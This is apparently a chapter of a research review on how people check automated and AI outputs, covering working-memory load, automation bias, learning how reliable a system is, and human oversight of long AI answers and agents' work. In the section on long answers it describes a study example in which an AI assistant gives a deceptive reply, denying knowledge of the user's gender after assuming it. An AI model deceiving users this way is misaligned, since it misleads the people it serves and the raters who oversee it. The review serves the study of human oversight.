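When people judge probabilities, they often neglect the base rate, which is how common something is before considering any evidence about the particular case. In the disease problem, the base rate is 1%. In *An indirect debiasing method*, Lee (2019) tested whether a hidden reminder would make people pay more attention to the base rate, and whether it would still work when their working memory was occupied.

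The 115 participants, all business students, first looked for vowels in strings of letters on a screen. For half of them, words such as "probability", "ratio" and "odds" flashed for 20 milliseconds before the strings. All participants then memorised a two- or nine-digit number. While holding it in mind, they read that 17.6% of the people in a sample were professors, read a description of one person who sounded like a professor, and estimated the probability that this person was one. Lee left out 13 people who had recalled four or fewer of the nine digits, though including them did not change the pattern.

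| Average estimate that the person was a professor | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit number | 80% | 51% |
| Nine-digit number | 75% | 75% |

The reminder moved the average estimate 29 points towards the base rate when people had two digits to remember, but had no effect when they had nine. People without a reminder neglected the base rate under either load, so the longer number did not make their estimates any worse.

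Lee suggests that the memory load may have interfered with reading. The base rate came early in the problem and the description near the end, so participants rehearsing nine digits may have failed to connect the two. A checker could have the same difficulty with a long report that gives the prevalence of a disease on one page and the test result on another.

The description was evidence, so the right answer was probably above the base rate of 17.6%, but the problem did not contain enough information to calculate it. An estimate closer to 17.6% was therefore not necessarily more accurate. A quarter of the participants given a reminder and a two-digit number answered exactly 17.6%, which means they ignored the description. The four groups also had only about 25 people each, so the result needs repeating. Still, it raises the possibility that on-screen warnings also become less effective when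 a checker is busy, even though they are far more noticeable than words flashed for 20 milliseconds.

### Doubting a correct answer

A checker who calculates 7.8% but sees 80% on the screen has to decide which figure to believe. That decision depends partly on metacognitive monitoring, or judging how well one's own thinking has gone. *Effects of Working Memory Capacity on Metacognitive Monitoring* (Komori, 2016) examined how memory load affects this monitoring.

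Japanese students listened to sets of two to five sentences, judging whether each sentence was true and remembering its first word. After each set, they recalled the words and rated their confidence in each from 0% to 100%. Komori compared the 25 students with the best memory scores to the 25 with the worst. The two groups recalled similar shares of the words from two-sentence sets (96% and 91%), but with five-sentence sets the shares were 84% and 57%.

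Komori reports that the high-capacity group was also better at distinguishing its correct answers from its mistakes, averaging 0.80 on a discrimination index, compared with 0.71 for the low-capacity group. To calculate the index, Komori added up a person's confidence in correct words, subtracted their confidence in wrong ones, and divided by the number of words. A person can therefore score higher just by making fewer mistakes. Someone who is always 90% confident in right words and 60% confident in wrong ones would score 0.84 if 4% of their words were wrong and 0.72 if 12% were. The groups' average confidence and bias scores imply error rates of about 4% and 12%, so much of the reported difference could come from better recall rather than better monitoring.

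The results for correct words do not have this problem. As the sets grew from two sentences to five, average confidence in correctly recalled words fell from 91% to 86% in the high-capacity group and from 85% to 79% in the low-capacity group. The longest sets always came last, so tiredness may have contributed to this fall. Students were also less confident in a correctly recalled word if they had misjudged whether its sentence was true.

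If the same thing happens with arithmetic, a busy checker could reach the right answer but trust it too little. They would then be more likely to accept the 80% on the screen, much as the doctors in the heart-sound trial gave up correct judgements when the AI disagreed. Komori's students saw no competing answer, so the experiment does not test whether people would defer to one.

### Two predictions about the displayed figure

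A displayed figure could reduce how much people have to hold in working memory. Someone calculating an answer from scratch must remember the subtotals until the end, while someone checking a displayed figure can look for one fact that contradicts it. For the displayed 80%, that fact is that only 10 of the 1,000 people are ill. If people check figures this way, the display should help them most when their working memory is already busy.

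The displayed probability could also take up working memory, because the checker has to keep it separate from their own subtotals. It also gives a busy person a reason to skip the calculation, since a finished answer is already there. Information overload may similarly have kept people from noticing the extra bathrooms in the apartment-price experiments. If these effects occur, the display should do the most harm when the checker's working memory is already heavily loaded.

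An experiment could decide between the two by giving all participants the same worked calculations, some with a planted mistake. Half would also see the program's final figure, and half of each group would have to remember a long number while checking. The detection rates in this table are invented to illustrate each prediction.

| | Light load | Heavy load | Effect of the heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|
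| Figure hidden | 60% | 40% | −20 points |
| Figure shown, if it relieves memory | 60% | 52% | −8 points |
| Figure shown, if it takes up capacity | 56% | 24% | −32 points |

The researchers would also need the false-alarm rate in each condition, to tell a loss of sensitivity from a stricter criterion.

No known experiment has tested how the display and memory load combine, so any claim about their joint effect is an inference from studies of other tasks. The display could make some errors easier to catch and others harder. A checker can easily see that a figure as far off as 80% is wrong. A figure of 8.4% would pass the same quick check, and a busy checker may then stop before the last step, which someone working out the answer themselves would have reached.

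### Handing over part of the work

People use automation to lighten their mental work when they have the choice. Wahn, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Offloading under cognitive load*, asked 52 university students to follow moving objects on a screen. Each trial began with 19 objects, six of them marked as targets. The marks then disappeared, the objects moved for 11 seconds, and the students had to pick out the targets they had chosen to follow. They gained a point for each correct choice and lost one for each mistake.

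Working alone, the students chose to follow about 3.4 targets on average. When an algorithm followed the rest, they chose 2.7 in the first experiment and 2.2 in the second, in which the researchers told them the algorithm never made mistakes. Their accuracy on the targets they kept rose from 94% to 97% in the first experiment and from 93% to 97% in the second.

This supports the idea that automation can free capacity for the remaining work. But the algorithm was perfect, so the students had no errors to catch and no need to spend the freed capacity on checking it. In the first experiment, where they weren't told how accurate it was, 19% of the students tried to monitor the algorithm's targets but stopped after a few trials, once it seemed reliable. Stopping was sensible here, but it would leave a checker unprepared for a program that is accurate at first but later makes errors.

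Wahn and colleagues also did not vary the load. The task was demanding for everyone, so the experiments show that people hand over work in a demanding task but did not test whether they hand over more as the demands increase.

A displayed probability helps people differently from an algorithm that takes over some of the targets. The students handled some targets themselves and left the rest entirely to the algorithm. A checker who sees 80% is still responsible for the calculation the program has done, so the display saves effort only if it makes checking quicker or leads them to check less.

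*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* offers some evidence that a wrong cue can take extra effort to process. In one of its experiments, participants made decisions with an automated cue. Their processing was about as efficient as the baseline when the cue was right, and less efficient when it was wrong. Task difficulty made no significant difference. The paper uses "capacity" to mean a statistical measure of efficiency, not the number of items a person can hold in memory, so the link to working memory is indirect. Still, the results suggest that a display could demand the most effort when the checker needs to object.

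### Catching what automation misses

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) studied people who had to catch errors while their workload rose and fell. In an air traffic control simulation, 204 students watched for pairs of aircraft on course to come too close. For half the students, the automation highlighted aircraft flying at the same height on converging paths, and for the other half it resolved conflicts itself. In both groups it handled 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed six, which the students had to notice and resolve.

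Every three minutes, the simulation paused and the students rated their workload from 1 to 10. For each point a student's recent ratings rose above their own average, the odds that they would resolve a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. A student who usually resolves 80% of such conflicts would resolve about 70% when their ratings were one point above their average. Students who reported a higher workload than other students did not do significantly worse overall.

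The ratings came before the missed conflicts, so the students weren't just reporting that they had already failed. But Griffiths and colleagues did not assign the workload, and students who felt busier also tended to feel more tired, which predicted misses too. An earlier experiment by the same group, in which the automation resolved conflicts by itself, found no effect of workload. Participants in the new experiment reported higher workloads, which may have made an effect easier to detect.

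The misses were errors of omission, and the screen showed no wrong figure for the students to check, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether a displayed estimate would have helped them. The students' criterion for reporting a conflict is also uncertain, because the workload analysis covers missed conflicts but not false alarms.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, concludes that people monitor automation poorly when they have several tasks at once and manual work competes for their attention. This supports the prediction that busy checkers will skip the calculation.

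In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed prescribing errors that the software had not flagged and acted on alerts that were wrong. The researchers expected complex tasks and interruptions to increase these mistakes, but neither had an effect. When the software correctly flagged an error, participants made far fewer prescribing errors.

One possible reason for the disagreement is that a complex task does not always produce an output that is hard to check. Prescribing is more complicated for a patient who takes many medicines, but looking up whether two particular drugs interact may take the same few steps as before. Conversely, the disease problem has only three numbers, but checking an answer of 8.4% requires the whole calculation. Researchers have also lacked an agreed measure of complexity, so a "complex" task in one experiment may not be much more demanding than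 a "simple" one in another. An experiment on displayed estimates would need to vary how much work checking takes, or add a memory load directly, as Yin and colleagues did.

Higher trust alone also can't explain why people catch fewer errors when they are busy. Pearson et al. (2016) had 126 participants choose the safest route for a military convoy when an automated tool and a person gave conflicting advice. Trust in the automation fell as workload increased. In the air-traffic simulation, students were more likely to resolve missed conflicts when their trust was above their own average, perhaps because they had learned to predict what the automation would do. A busy person may therefore accept an output they don't especially trust, because they have no capacity left to check it.

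Conklin and colleagues propose a system for submarines that would send crew members fewer of an AI's reasoning traces when they are busy, judging how busy they are from data such as depth and nearby traffic. Its central claim is that such data can predict when people will review worse. They describe this claim as a hypothesis and have not tested the system.

### People with less working memory

Rovira and colleagues came closest to combining the two factors. They compared people with different working-memory abilities using automation that was sometimes wrong and did varying amounts of the work. The research group's summary, *Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust* (catlab, 2016), reports that automation that did more of the work improved performance when it was right and worsened it when it was wrong, especially for people with lower working memory.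 These people also tended to trust the automation more.

This pattern fits the prediction that people with little spare working memory are the most tempted to accept a finished answer. Their greater trust may have been partly reasonable, because people who find a task hard have more to gain from help that is usually right. But it also hurt their performance more when the help was wrong.

The comparison differs from the missing experiment because it varied how much of the work was automated, rather than whether a probability was displayed, and compared people with low and high memory spans, rather than testing high-span people while they were busy. Not every study has found a clear relationship between working memory and performance with automation. An employer who chose checkers by their memory scores would be relying on weak evidence, and would still not know how well those checkers perform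 when they have several other things to do.

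## Remembering past errors and one's own judgements

People who check automated outputs also rely on memories that last longer than a single calculation. A pharmacist might reject a dose because she remembers the usual one, because the program got a similar case wrong last week, or because she had a different figure in mind before she looked at the screen.

### Answering from memory

To check a remembered fact, people can only search their memory and decide whether what comes to mind is good enough. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how wrong answers from an AI affect that decision. In five experiments, they asked a total of 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer.

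The researchers chose these questions because the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. The details the questions ask about seldom appear in the online text that models learn from. The results therefore show how people respond to wrong answers, not how often AI gives them. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, got the hardest question wrong but often answered the others correctly.

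In four of the experiments, participants with access to the AI could choose whether to ask it. In the fifth, its answer appeared automatically, as a displayed output would. The table gives the results of that experiment as shares of all questions. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the other two rows. Where money was at stake, participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

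| | No AI answer | AI answer shown | No AI answer, money at stake | AI answer shown, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |
| Declined to answer | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| Wrong | 38% | 92% | 34% | 79% |

With no money at stake, showing the AI's answer raised the share of wrong answers by 54 percentage points. About 34 of those points came from fewer "I don't know" answers, and the other 20 from fewer correct answers. Money made people more careful, but at the rates in the table, someone who saw the AI's answers would still lose about 39 cents over six questions, compared with about 4 cents for someone who did not.

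Across all conditions without money at stake, accuracy was 27.5% without the AI and 9.2% with it. Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence only in the experiment where participants chose whether to ask the AI. Without money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 for people working alone and 75.9 for those with the AI. Nobody knows whether confidence rises as much when people see the AI's answer without asking for it. The paper had not been peer reviewed when Capraro discussed it with IBM Think.

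Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people require less certainty before committing to an answer when one is supplied. They argue that participants were not delegating sensibly, because the AI was nearly always wrong, but the participants did not know this. Someone who believed from experience that chatbots are right three times out of four would have had good reason to copy the answer and report a confidence of 75. The experiments also contained almost no correct AI answers, so they cannot show how often people would have rejected a correct answer.

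It is also unclear how the AI's answer displaced the correct ones. Some participants may have remembered the right colour but accepted the AI's answer anyway, which would be a change in their criterion for objecting. Others may have read the AI's answer without searching their memory, which would have left them with no evidence against it and reduced their sensitivity. Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer would help separate these explanations.

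### Learning how often a system is wrong

The film participants did not find out as they went along that the AI was unreliable. A checker who learns the correct answer after each case can build up an estimate of how often the system is right. Psychologists often describe this kind of learning with the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 100% if the program was right and 0% if it was wrong. The learning rate, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the outcome each time. Suppose a checker believes that a program is right 80% of the time and has a learning rate of 0.1. After an error, the estimate falls to 80 + 0.1 × (0 − 80) = 72%. A correct answer then raises it to 72 + 0.1 × (100 − 72) = 74.8%. It takes four correct answers in a row, including this one, to bring the estimate back above 80%.

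No single learning rate suits every situation. If a program's accuracy suddenly drops from 90% to 50%, a checker with a rate of 0.35 will on average estimate it at about 51% after ten cases, while a checker with a rate of 0.03 will still estimate it at about 80%. But the first checker's estimate will also fall from 90% to below 60% after a single error by a program that is working normally.

Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared the delta rule with other models of learning, using data from three experiments in which students classified ships with an automated aid. After each ship, the students saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the aid would be right about the next one. The aid's reliability changed without warning, for example from 95% to 55% after 40 ships. On average, the students' estimates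 moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it, and they depended heavily on the latest outcome.

The model that fitted best overall runs a slow and a fast delta rule at the same time. A person normally uses the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the gap between them exceeds a threshold, because a large gap suggests that something has changed. The example below uses learning rates of 0.03 and 0.35 and a threshold of 30 points, close to the averages Strickland and colleagues found in several conditions.

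| | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap in points | Estimate used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 80% | 0 | 80% |
| After an error | 78% | 52% | 26 | 78% |
| After a second error | 75% | 34% | 41 | 34% |
| After a correct answer | 76% | 57% | 19 | 76% |

The first error hardly lowers the person's trust, a second in a row destroys most of it, and one correct answer restores it. A checker whose trust changed this way would examine the program's work closely after two errors in a row, then relax after one correct answer, even if the program were still faulty.

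Some students did not seem to learn at all. Among those whose answers clearly favoured one model, a model with no learning fitted best for between 7% and 47%, depending on the condition. The highest share was in a condition where the aid's reliability fell from 90% to 70% for 40 ships and then recovered. The researchers had told these students beforehand that the aid had been 90% reliable.

Even a checker with a perfect memory would need time to notice such a small fault. Ten cases are often too few to tell a program that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time. In ten cases, the first has a 7% chance of making three or more errors, and the second has a 38% chance of making two or fewer.

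### The timing of an error

If people give the most weight to the latest outcomes, a recent error should reduce trust more than an old one. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single error in a run of 14 outputs lowers the final estimate by 10 points if it comes last, but by only about 2.5 if it comes first. In a plain average of all 14 outcomes, the error would lower the estimate by about 7 points regardless of its position.

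In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) tested how the timing of an AI's error affects trust in a study of 364 people. Each participant saw an AI check 14 images, either for security risks in a military setting or for content harmful to children on social media. The AI either made no mistake or wrongly flagged one harmless image at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. Participants then rated their trust in it.

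Trust depended on the timing and seriousness of the error as well as on accuracy. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could distort people's trust by arranging outputs so that a session ends well. But participants gave their ratings just after the last image, when a late error was still fresh, and its effect might have faded by the next day. The experiment also measured trust rather than error detection. Earlier robot studies reviewed by Freel and colleagues had conflicting results about timing. One found that late failures damaged trust most, while another found that severe early failures did.

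### Beliefs that stay the same

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how much people's beliefs about an AI changed each time it succeeded or failed. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated AI on three tasks, in varying order. The AI was right 30% of the time about grammatical errors, 60% about travel plans and 90% about questions on pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants either gave their own answer or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

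The researchers compared these changes with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. For a system whose accuracy never changes, Bayes' rule works like a delta rule with a learning rate that shrinks as evidence builds up. Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 70% and gives it the weight of nine past cases. The first new outcome then counts as one case in ten, so an error should lower the estimate by a tenth, to 63%. On average, participants changed their estimates by about half as much as Bayes' rule required.

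That average is misleading. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a later analysis of the same data, found that 67% of the stated beliefs did not change from one round to the next. When people did change their estimate, they moved it by about as much as Bayes' rule required. The second finding is only descriptive, because it excludes rounds with no visible change and so leaves out the weakest responses. Some participants may also have changed their minds slightly without bothering to enter a new number.

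Still, people who never changed their estimate of the AI's accuracy ended up with worse estimates than those who did. At the start of a task, both groups' estimates were off by about 30 points on average. By the end, the error was still about 30 points for those who never changed their estimate but had fallen to 21 for the others.

Beliefs about the AI's accuracy also carried over between tasks. For every 10 points higher people's estimates were at the end of one task, their estimates at the start of the next were about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational standard, which seems too strict because the same assistant did all three tasks and success at one is some evidence of general quality. But a checker who has just watched the AI answer picture questions well could start out trusting its grammar too much. Participants were more likely to hand a decision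 to the AI when they believed it was accurate, so such a mistaken belief can affect how many errors get through.

### Learning without feedback

Participants in the ship and multi-task experiments learned the correct answer after every case. GPs using QRISK2 had no such feedback, and the fault may have gone unnoticed for years.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much feedback matters. In their first experiment, 123 students answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right, right half the time or always wrong, and the students saw the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's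 answer.

The chatbot persuaded 95% of the students when it had always been right before, 80% when it had been right half the time, and 61% when it had always been wrong. About 40% might have switched answers by chance, because each student had been unsure about the fifth question. The students whose chatbot had always been wrong knew it was unreliable, rating the frequency of its errors at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, but most still accepted its next argument.

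In the fifth conversation, students across all three groups accepted 82% of the chatbot's wrong answers and 76% of its right ones. If a refusal to switch counts as an objection, the detection rate was 18%, the false-alarm rate was 24% and d′ was about −0.2. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, so the students showed no ability to tell good arguments from bad ones.

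Without feedback, a chatbot's record made no useful difference to how often people followed it. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people with feedback followed consistently right chatbots 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48% respectively.

A simple model shows why a checker who gets no feedback has trouble noticing that a system has become worse. Suppose the checker assumes that every output they flag is wrong and every output they accept is right. If e is the true share of wrong outputs, H the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the checker will believe that the share of wrong outputs is

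F + e × (H − F)

If a checker has a detection rate (H) of 40% and a false-alarm rate (F) of 8%, a true error rate of 10% appears to the checker as 11.2%. If the true rate doubles to 20%, the apparent rate rises only to 14.4%. For a checker who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones, H equals F, and the apparent rate stays the same however much the true rate changes. By this reasoning, a displayed estimate that narrows the difference between H and F lets errors through and makes it harder for the checker to learn that the system is producing more of them.

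### Learning to correct a confidence score

A checker who gets feedback can also learn how informative a system's confidence scores are. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots, an AI's answer about which colour was the most common, and the AI's confidence. Participants judged whether the answer was right and then learned whether they were correct. The colours were equally common, so only the confidence score could help participants judge the answer. The AI was right half the time.

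The researchers randomly assigned participants to see confidence scores that were roughly accurate, too high, too low or reversed, meaning that wrong answers had higher scores than right ones. When the scores were too high, an answer with a score of 75% was as likely to be wrong as right. The table compares the first and last ten of the 50 rounds for three of the groups. The early false-alarm rate for the group whose scores were too high was calculated from that group's overall accuracy, and the d′ values were calculated from the average rates.

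| Scores | Detection rate, early → late | False-alarm rate, early → late | d′, early → late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly accurate | 52% → 82% | 28% → 10% | 0.6 → 2.2 |
| Too high | 38% → 81% | about 28% → 8% | 0.3 → 2.3 |
| Reversed | 32% → 65% | 49% → 27% | −0.4 → 1.0 |

People who saw inflated scores missed more errors at first, but by the end they did about as well as those who saw accurate scores. Scores that were too low also caused no lasting problems, and accuracy in that group rose from 62% to 88%. People can therefore learn to correct for scores that are consistently too high or too low.

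Participants who saw reversed scores had much more trouble learning. Of these, 44% were still right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Li and Steyvers explain the results with a form of the delta rule that updates two beliefs after each outcome: how far to trust the AI in general, and how much a difference in its scores reflects a difference in accuracy. Nearly everyone with reversed scores first expected high confidence to mean high accuracy. Those who failed to learn were much slower to revise their belief about the scores.

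The task was unusually favourable to learning. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones so sharply that an ideal observer could have been right 97% of the time. Half the answers were wrong, so each participant had about 25 errors to learn from in 50 rounds. A system that is right 95% of the time would make only two or three errors in 50 cases, so a checker would need far longer to learn what its wrong answers look like. Participants could not examine the answers themselves, so the experiment does not show whether people still look for mistakes while they are learning about scores.

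### Remembering one's own first estimate

Checkers can learn from a disagreement only if they remember it correctly. Suppose a GP estimates a patient's risk at 14% and then sees 9% on the screen. If the GP later remembers an estimate of 11%, the disagreement seems to have been two points instead of five, and no longer seems worth reporting.

Research on writing suggests that using AI can make it harder for people to remember which work was their own. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) describes an experiment in which 184 people came up with ideas and wrote them out, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they had to say which ideas and texts had involved the AI. They were less likely to identify the source correctly when they had used AI, especially if it had helped with only the idea or only the text.

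Applying this result to a checker's first estimate is an inference, because the participants were remembering who had produced something and the GP has to remember a number. Writing with a chatbot also mixes the person's contributions with the chatbot's, while a checker who judges first has a complete estimate before seeing the system's figure.

The GP's problem is closer to hindsight bias, the tendency to remember one's earlier judgement as nearer to the truth than it was. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth reported on people who had estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. For events they believed had happened, these people later tended to remember their estimates as higher than they were. But they thought they knew what had happened, whereas a displayed estimate is only a claim about the answer. A checker who doubts that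 claim may be less likely to misremember their own judgement as closer to it.

No known experiment has tested whether seeing a wrong estimate changes a checker's memory of their own estimate. Researchers could ask people to estimate a set of risks, show them an algorithm's figures for half of the cases, and ask them a week later to recall their original estimates. If the recalled estimates moved towards the algorithm's figures only for the cases where people saw them, the display would be the likely cause. Including both right and wrong figures would show whether doubting a figure keeps it from changing people's memory of their own estimates.

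Such a shift could also distort how checkers assess their own judgement. A doctor who was right when the system was wrong, but who remembers having agreed with it, would count the error as their own as well as the system's. After enough such cases, the doctor would trust their own judgement less than they should and would be more likely to give up a correct answer the next time the system disagreed.

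## Errors in long answers and agents' work

Most of the checkers described so far judged a single figure or a short answer. Language models also write pages of reasoning, and AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps on their own, produce finished work such as a spreadsheet or a program. One wrong step can make the whole output wrong, and a verdict or probability for the whole does not show where that step is. In experiments on long outputs, people have mostly seen suggested answers, arguments or records of an agent's actions. None isolated the effect of a displayed probability, so they provide only indirect evidence about it.

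### One wrong step among many

Suppose a program solves a problem in 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the answer, the chance of a correct answer is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A displayed estimate of 67% would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't show whether a particular solution has a mistake or which step it is in, so the checker would still have to read all 20 steps.

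When people check every step, longer solutions give them more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a checker spots a wrong step 80% of the time and wrongly objects to 2% of the right ones. For a single step, d′ is about 2.9. In a 20-step solution, the checker will object to at least one step in 33% of correct solutions and in 86% of solutions with exactly one wrong step, so d′ for the whole solution falls to about 1.5, even though the checker judges each step as well as before. In about 6% of the faulty solutions, the checker will object only to steps that are right.

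Later steps also depend on earlier ones. If a tax calculation uses last year's rate in step 3, the arithmetic after that may still be correct, and a checker who starts at step 10 will find nothing wrong. Showing a separate probability for each step could direct the checker to step 3 if wrong steps tend to get lower probabilities.

Some errors show only when two steps are compared, because each looks right on its own. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of whether people can recognise deceptive messages. An AI assistant answered a question about eating disorders in a way that assumed the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the assistant said it had no information about this. The reply was deceptive, but it looks truthful to anyone who has forgotten the earlier answer.

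### Suggested answers and ready-made subtasks

That conversation was one of 3,957 items in eight datasets. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements of these items from 416 online raters, who decided, for example, whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse, and whether an AI's message was deceptive.

Unassisted raters saw only the question and its context. In a second condition, raters also saw up to three candidate answers from the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order, each with a short rationale but no probability. In a third, the model Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the others to the rater. The paper describes this interface as showing the model's confidence in each subtask, although a note on its worked examples seems to mean that raters did not see the confidence values.

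Three raters judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's answer. The researchers compared the committees' accuracy on items that the same model had got right or wrong when working alone. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the paper's other results.

| Correct committee answers | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
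| Candidate answers, Sonnet wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Candidate answers, Sonnet right | about 76% | about 84% |
| Subtasks from Gemini, all items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Subtasks, Gemini wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Subtasks, Gemini right | about 78% | about 89% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed when the committees saw Sonnet's candidate answers, but they corrected fewer of its errors. They were right on about 280 of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with about 500 without assistance. They were also wrong on about 190 fewer of the items that Sonnet got right, which offset most of the loss. The lost corrections matter because another AI could not easily have supplied them. On seven of the eight datasets, unassisted committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, even though Gemini was more accurate overall.

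In the household robot results, assistance seems to have made committees less willing to call a task unsafe (a change in criterion). When the tasks were described in detail, committees recognised 89.7% of the unsafe ones without assistance, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. Their accuracy on safe tasks rose with assistance, so they also raised fewer false alarms.

Seeing alternatives rarely helped raters notice when the model's preferred answer was wrong, although the researchers had hoped it would. When the preferred candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who chose a listed answer picked the right one only 11% of the time in a dataset on deception and 16% in one on people's preferences between two replies. The raters did not know which candidate the model preferred, but its rationale for that candidate may have been more persuasive. In the conversation about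 eating disorders, all three unassisted raters recognised the deception in less than a minute. Two of the three raters who saw candidate answers did not, although one of the candidates pointed to the contradiction.

The subtasks were meant to leave the uncertain parts of a question to people. But on questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none open in 86.5% of sessions, so raters mostly reviewed the model's work.

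Breaking a question into subtasks can also create new errors. One item asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain Danish singer-songwriter and 60 years after a certain Danish producer. Gemini had the right answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, but raters saw only its subtasks. Each of the three raters relied on a different pre-filled fact about a person's birth year and named a different wrong director. Shi and colleagues picked this item from those with the largest effects, so it doesn't show how often subtasks mislead people.

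The comparison has several weaknesses. The researchers recruited raters separately for each condition, and their records do not confirm that assignment was random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. "Wrong" in the table refers to the answer a model gave on its own, which was not always the advice that raters saw. On two datasets, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they assisted people. Accuracy on one of these datasets fell by 26 points with candidate answers, and poor suggestions could explain part of the drop. The two kinds of assistance also came from different models, so the table cannot show which kind is better.

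An earlier study by an overlapping team found no such loss. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested assistance on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers with brief explanations. Their accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 28.4% for unassisted participants and 37.7% for the AI. On questions the AI got right, assisted participants were 17.4 points more accurate than unassisted ones. On questions it got wrong, they were 5.3 points more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

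These results come from 122 test questions, of which the AI answered 46 correctly. The two gains therefore seem to amount to about eight and four questions, too few to rule out a real benefit when the AI is wrong. The choice of questions may also explain why accuracy did not fall as it did in the larger study. A model's second suggestion is more likely to be right when the model's confidence is low. But Xu and colleagues found that participants tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

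They also tested subtasks. With subtasks, accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not change on questions about deception. When a suspicious conversation contained gardening advice, for example, the model produced subtasks about gardening and none about the assistant's suspicious behavior, so a person could answer them all correctly and still miss the problem. Each result is based on only a small share of the 122 questions. The paper is also inconsistent about whether participants saw the model's own answers to the subtasks, so it is unclear how much they could have relied on those answers.

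### Arguments and online research

A checker who doubts a long answer can question the AI or look up its claims. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches on difficult questions about medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants knew that the AI was right most of the time but saw no probability for any particular answer.

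In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, and the AI's initial answer was wrong on one of them. Participants gave a probability for each answer, questioned a chatbot, and then gave a final probability. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting the AI's initial answer every time.

Participants were right in 72 of the 192 cases in which the AI's initial answer was wrong, a detection rate of 37.5%. Their overall accuracy implies that they departed from about 18% of its correct answers, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. This probably overstates how well they detected errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the chatbot itself produced arguments for the right answer during the conversation. Participants got it to contradict itself, or worked out the answer from what they had learned by probing it, in only 40 of the 72.

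Half of the participants had first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This did not significantly change their overall accuracy, but they were right more often than the others when the AI's initial answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The candidate answers from Sonnet also came with reasons but did not help in this way. Unlike the people shown those answers, Recchia and colleagues' participants had already committed to a probability and then spent several minutes questioning the chatbot, which may have made them more willing to consider the opposing argument.

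The second experiment replaced the conversation with online research. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They gave a probability three times for each question, first before seeing GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then after reading them, and finally after researching the question for about 20 minutes. Half the freelancers also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

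The lists did not help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. Experts judged only about 40% of the listed points likely to guide a non-expert well. Recchia and colleagues also suggest that the lists added to participants' mental load and divided their attention, but they did not measure either. A separate group of ten people, who did their research without seeing the AI's answer, also averaged 73%.

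After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, but a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not eliminate the rise. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief. They suggest that participants who found support for any of the AI's claims became more confident in its conclusion.

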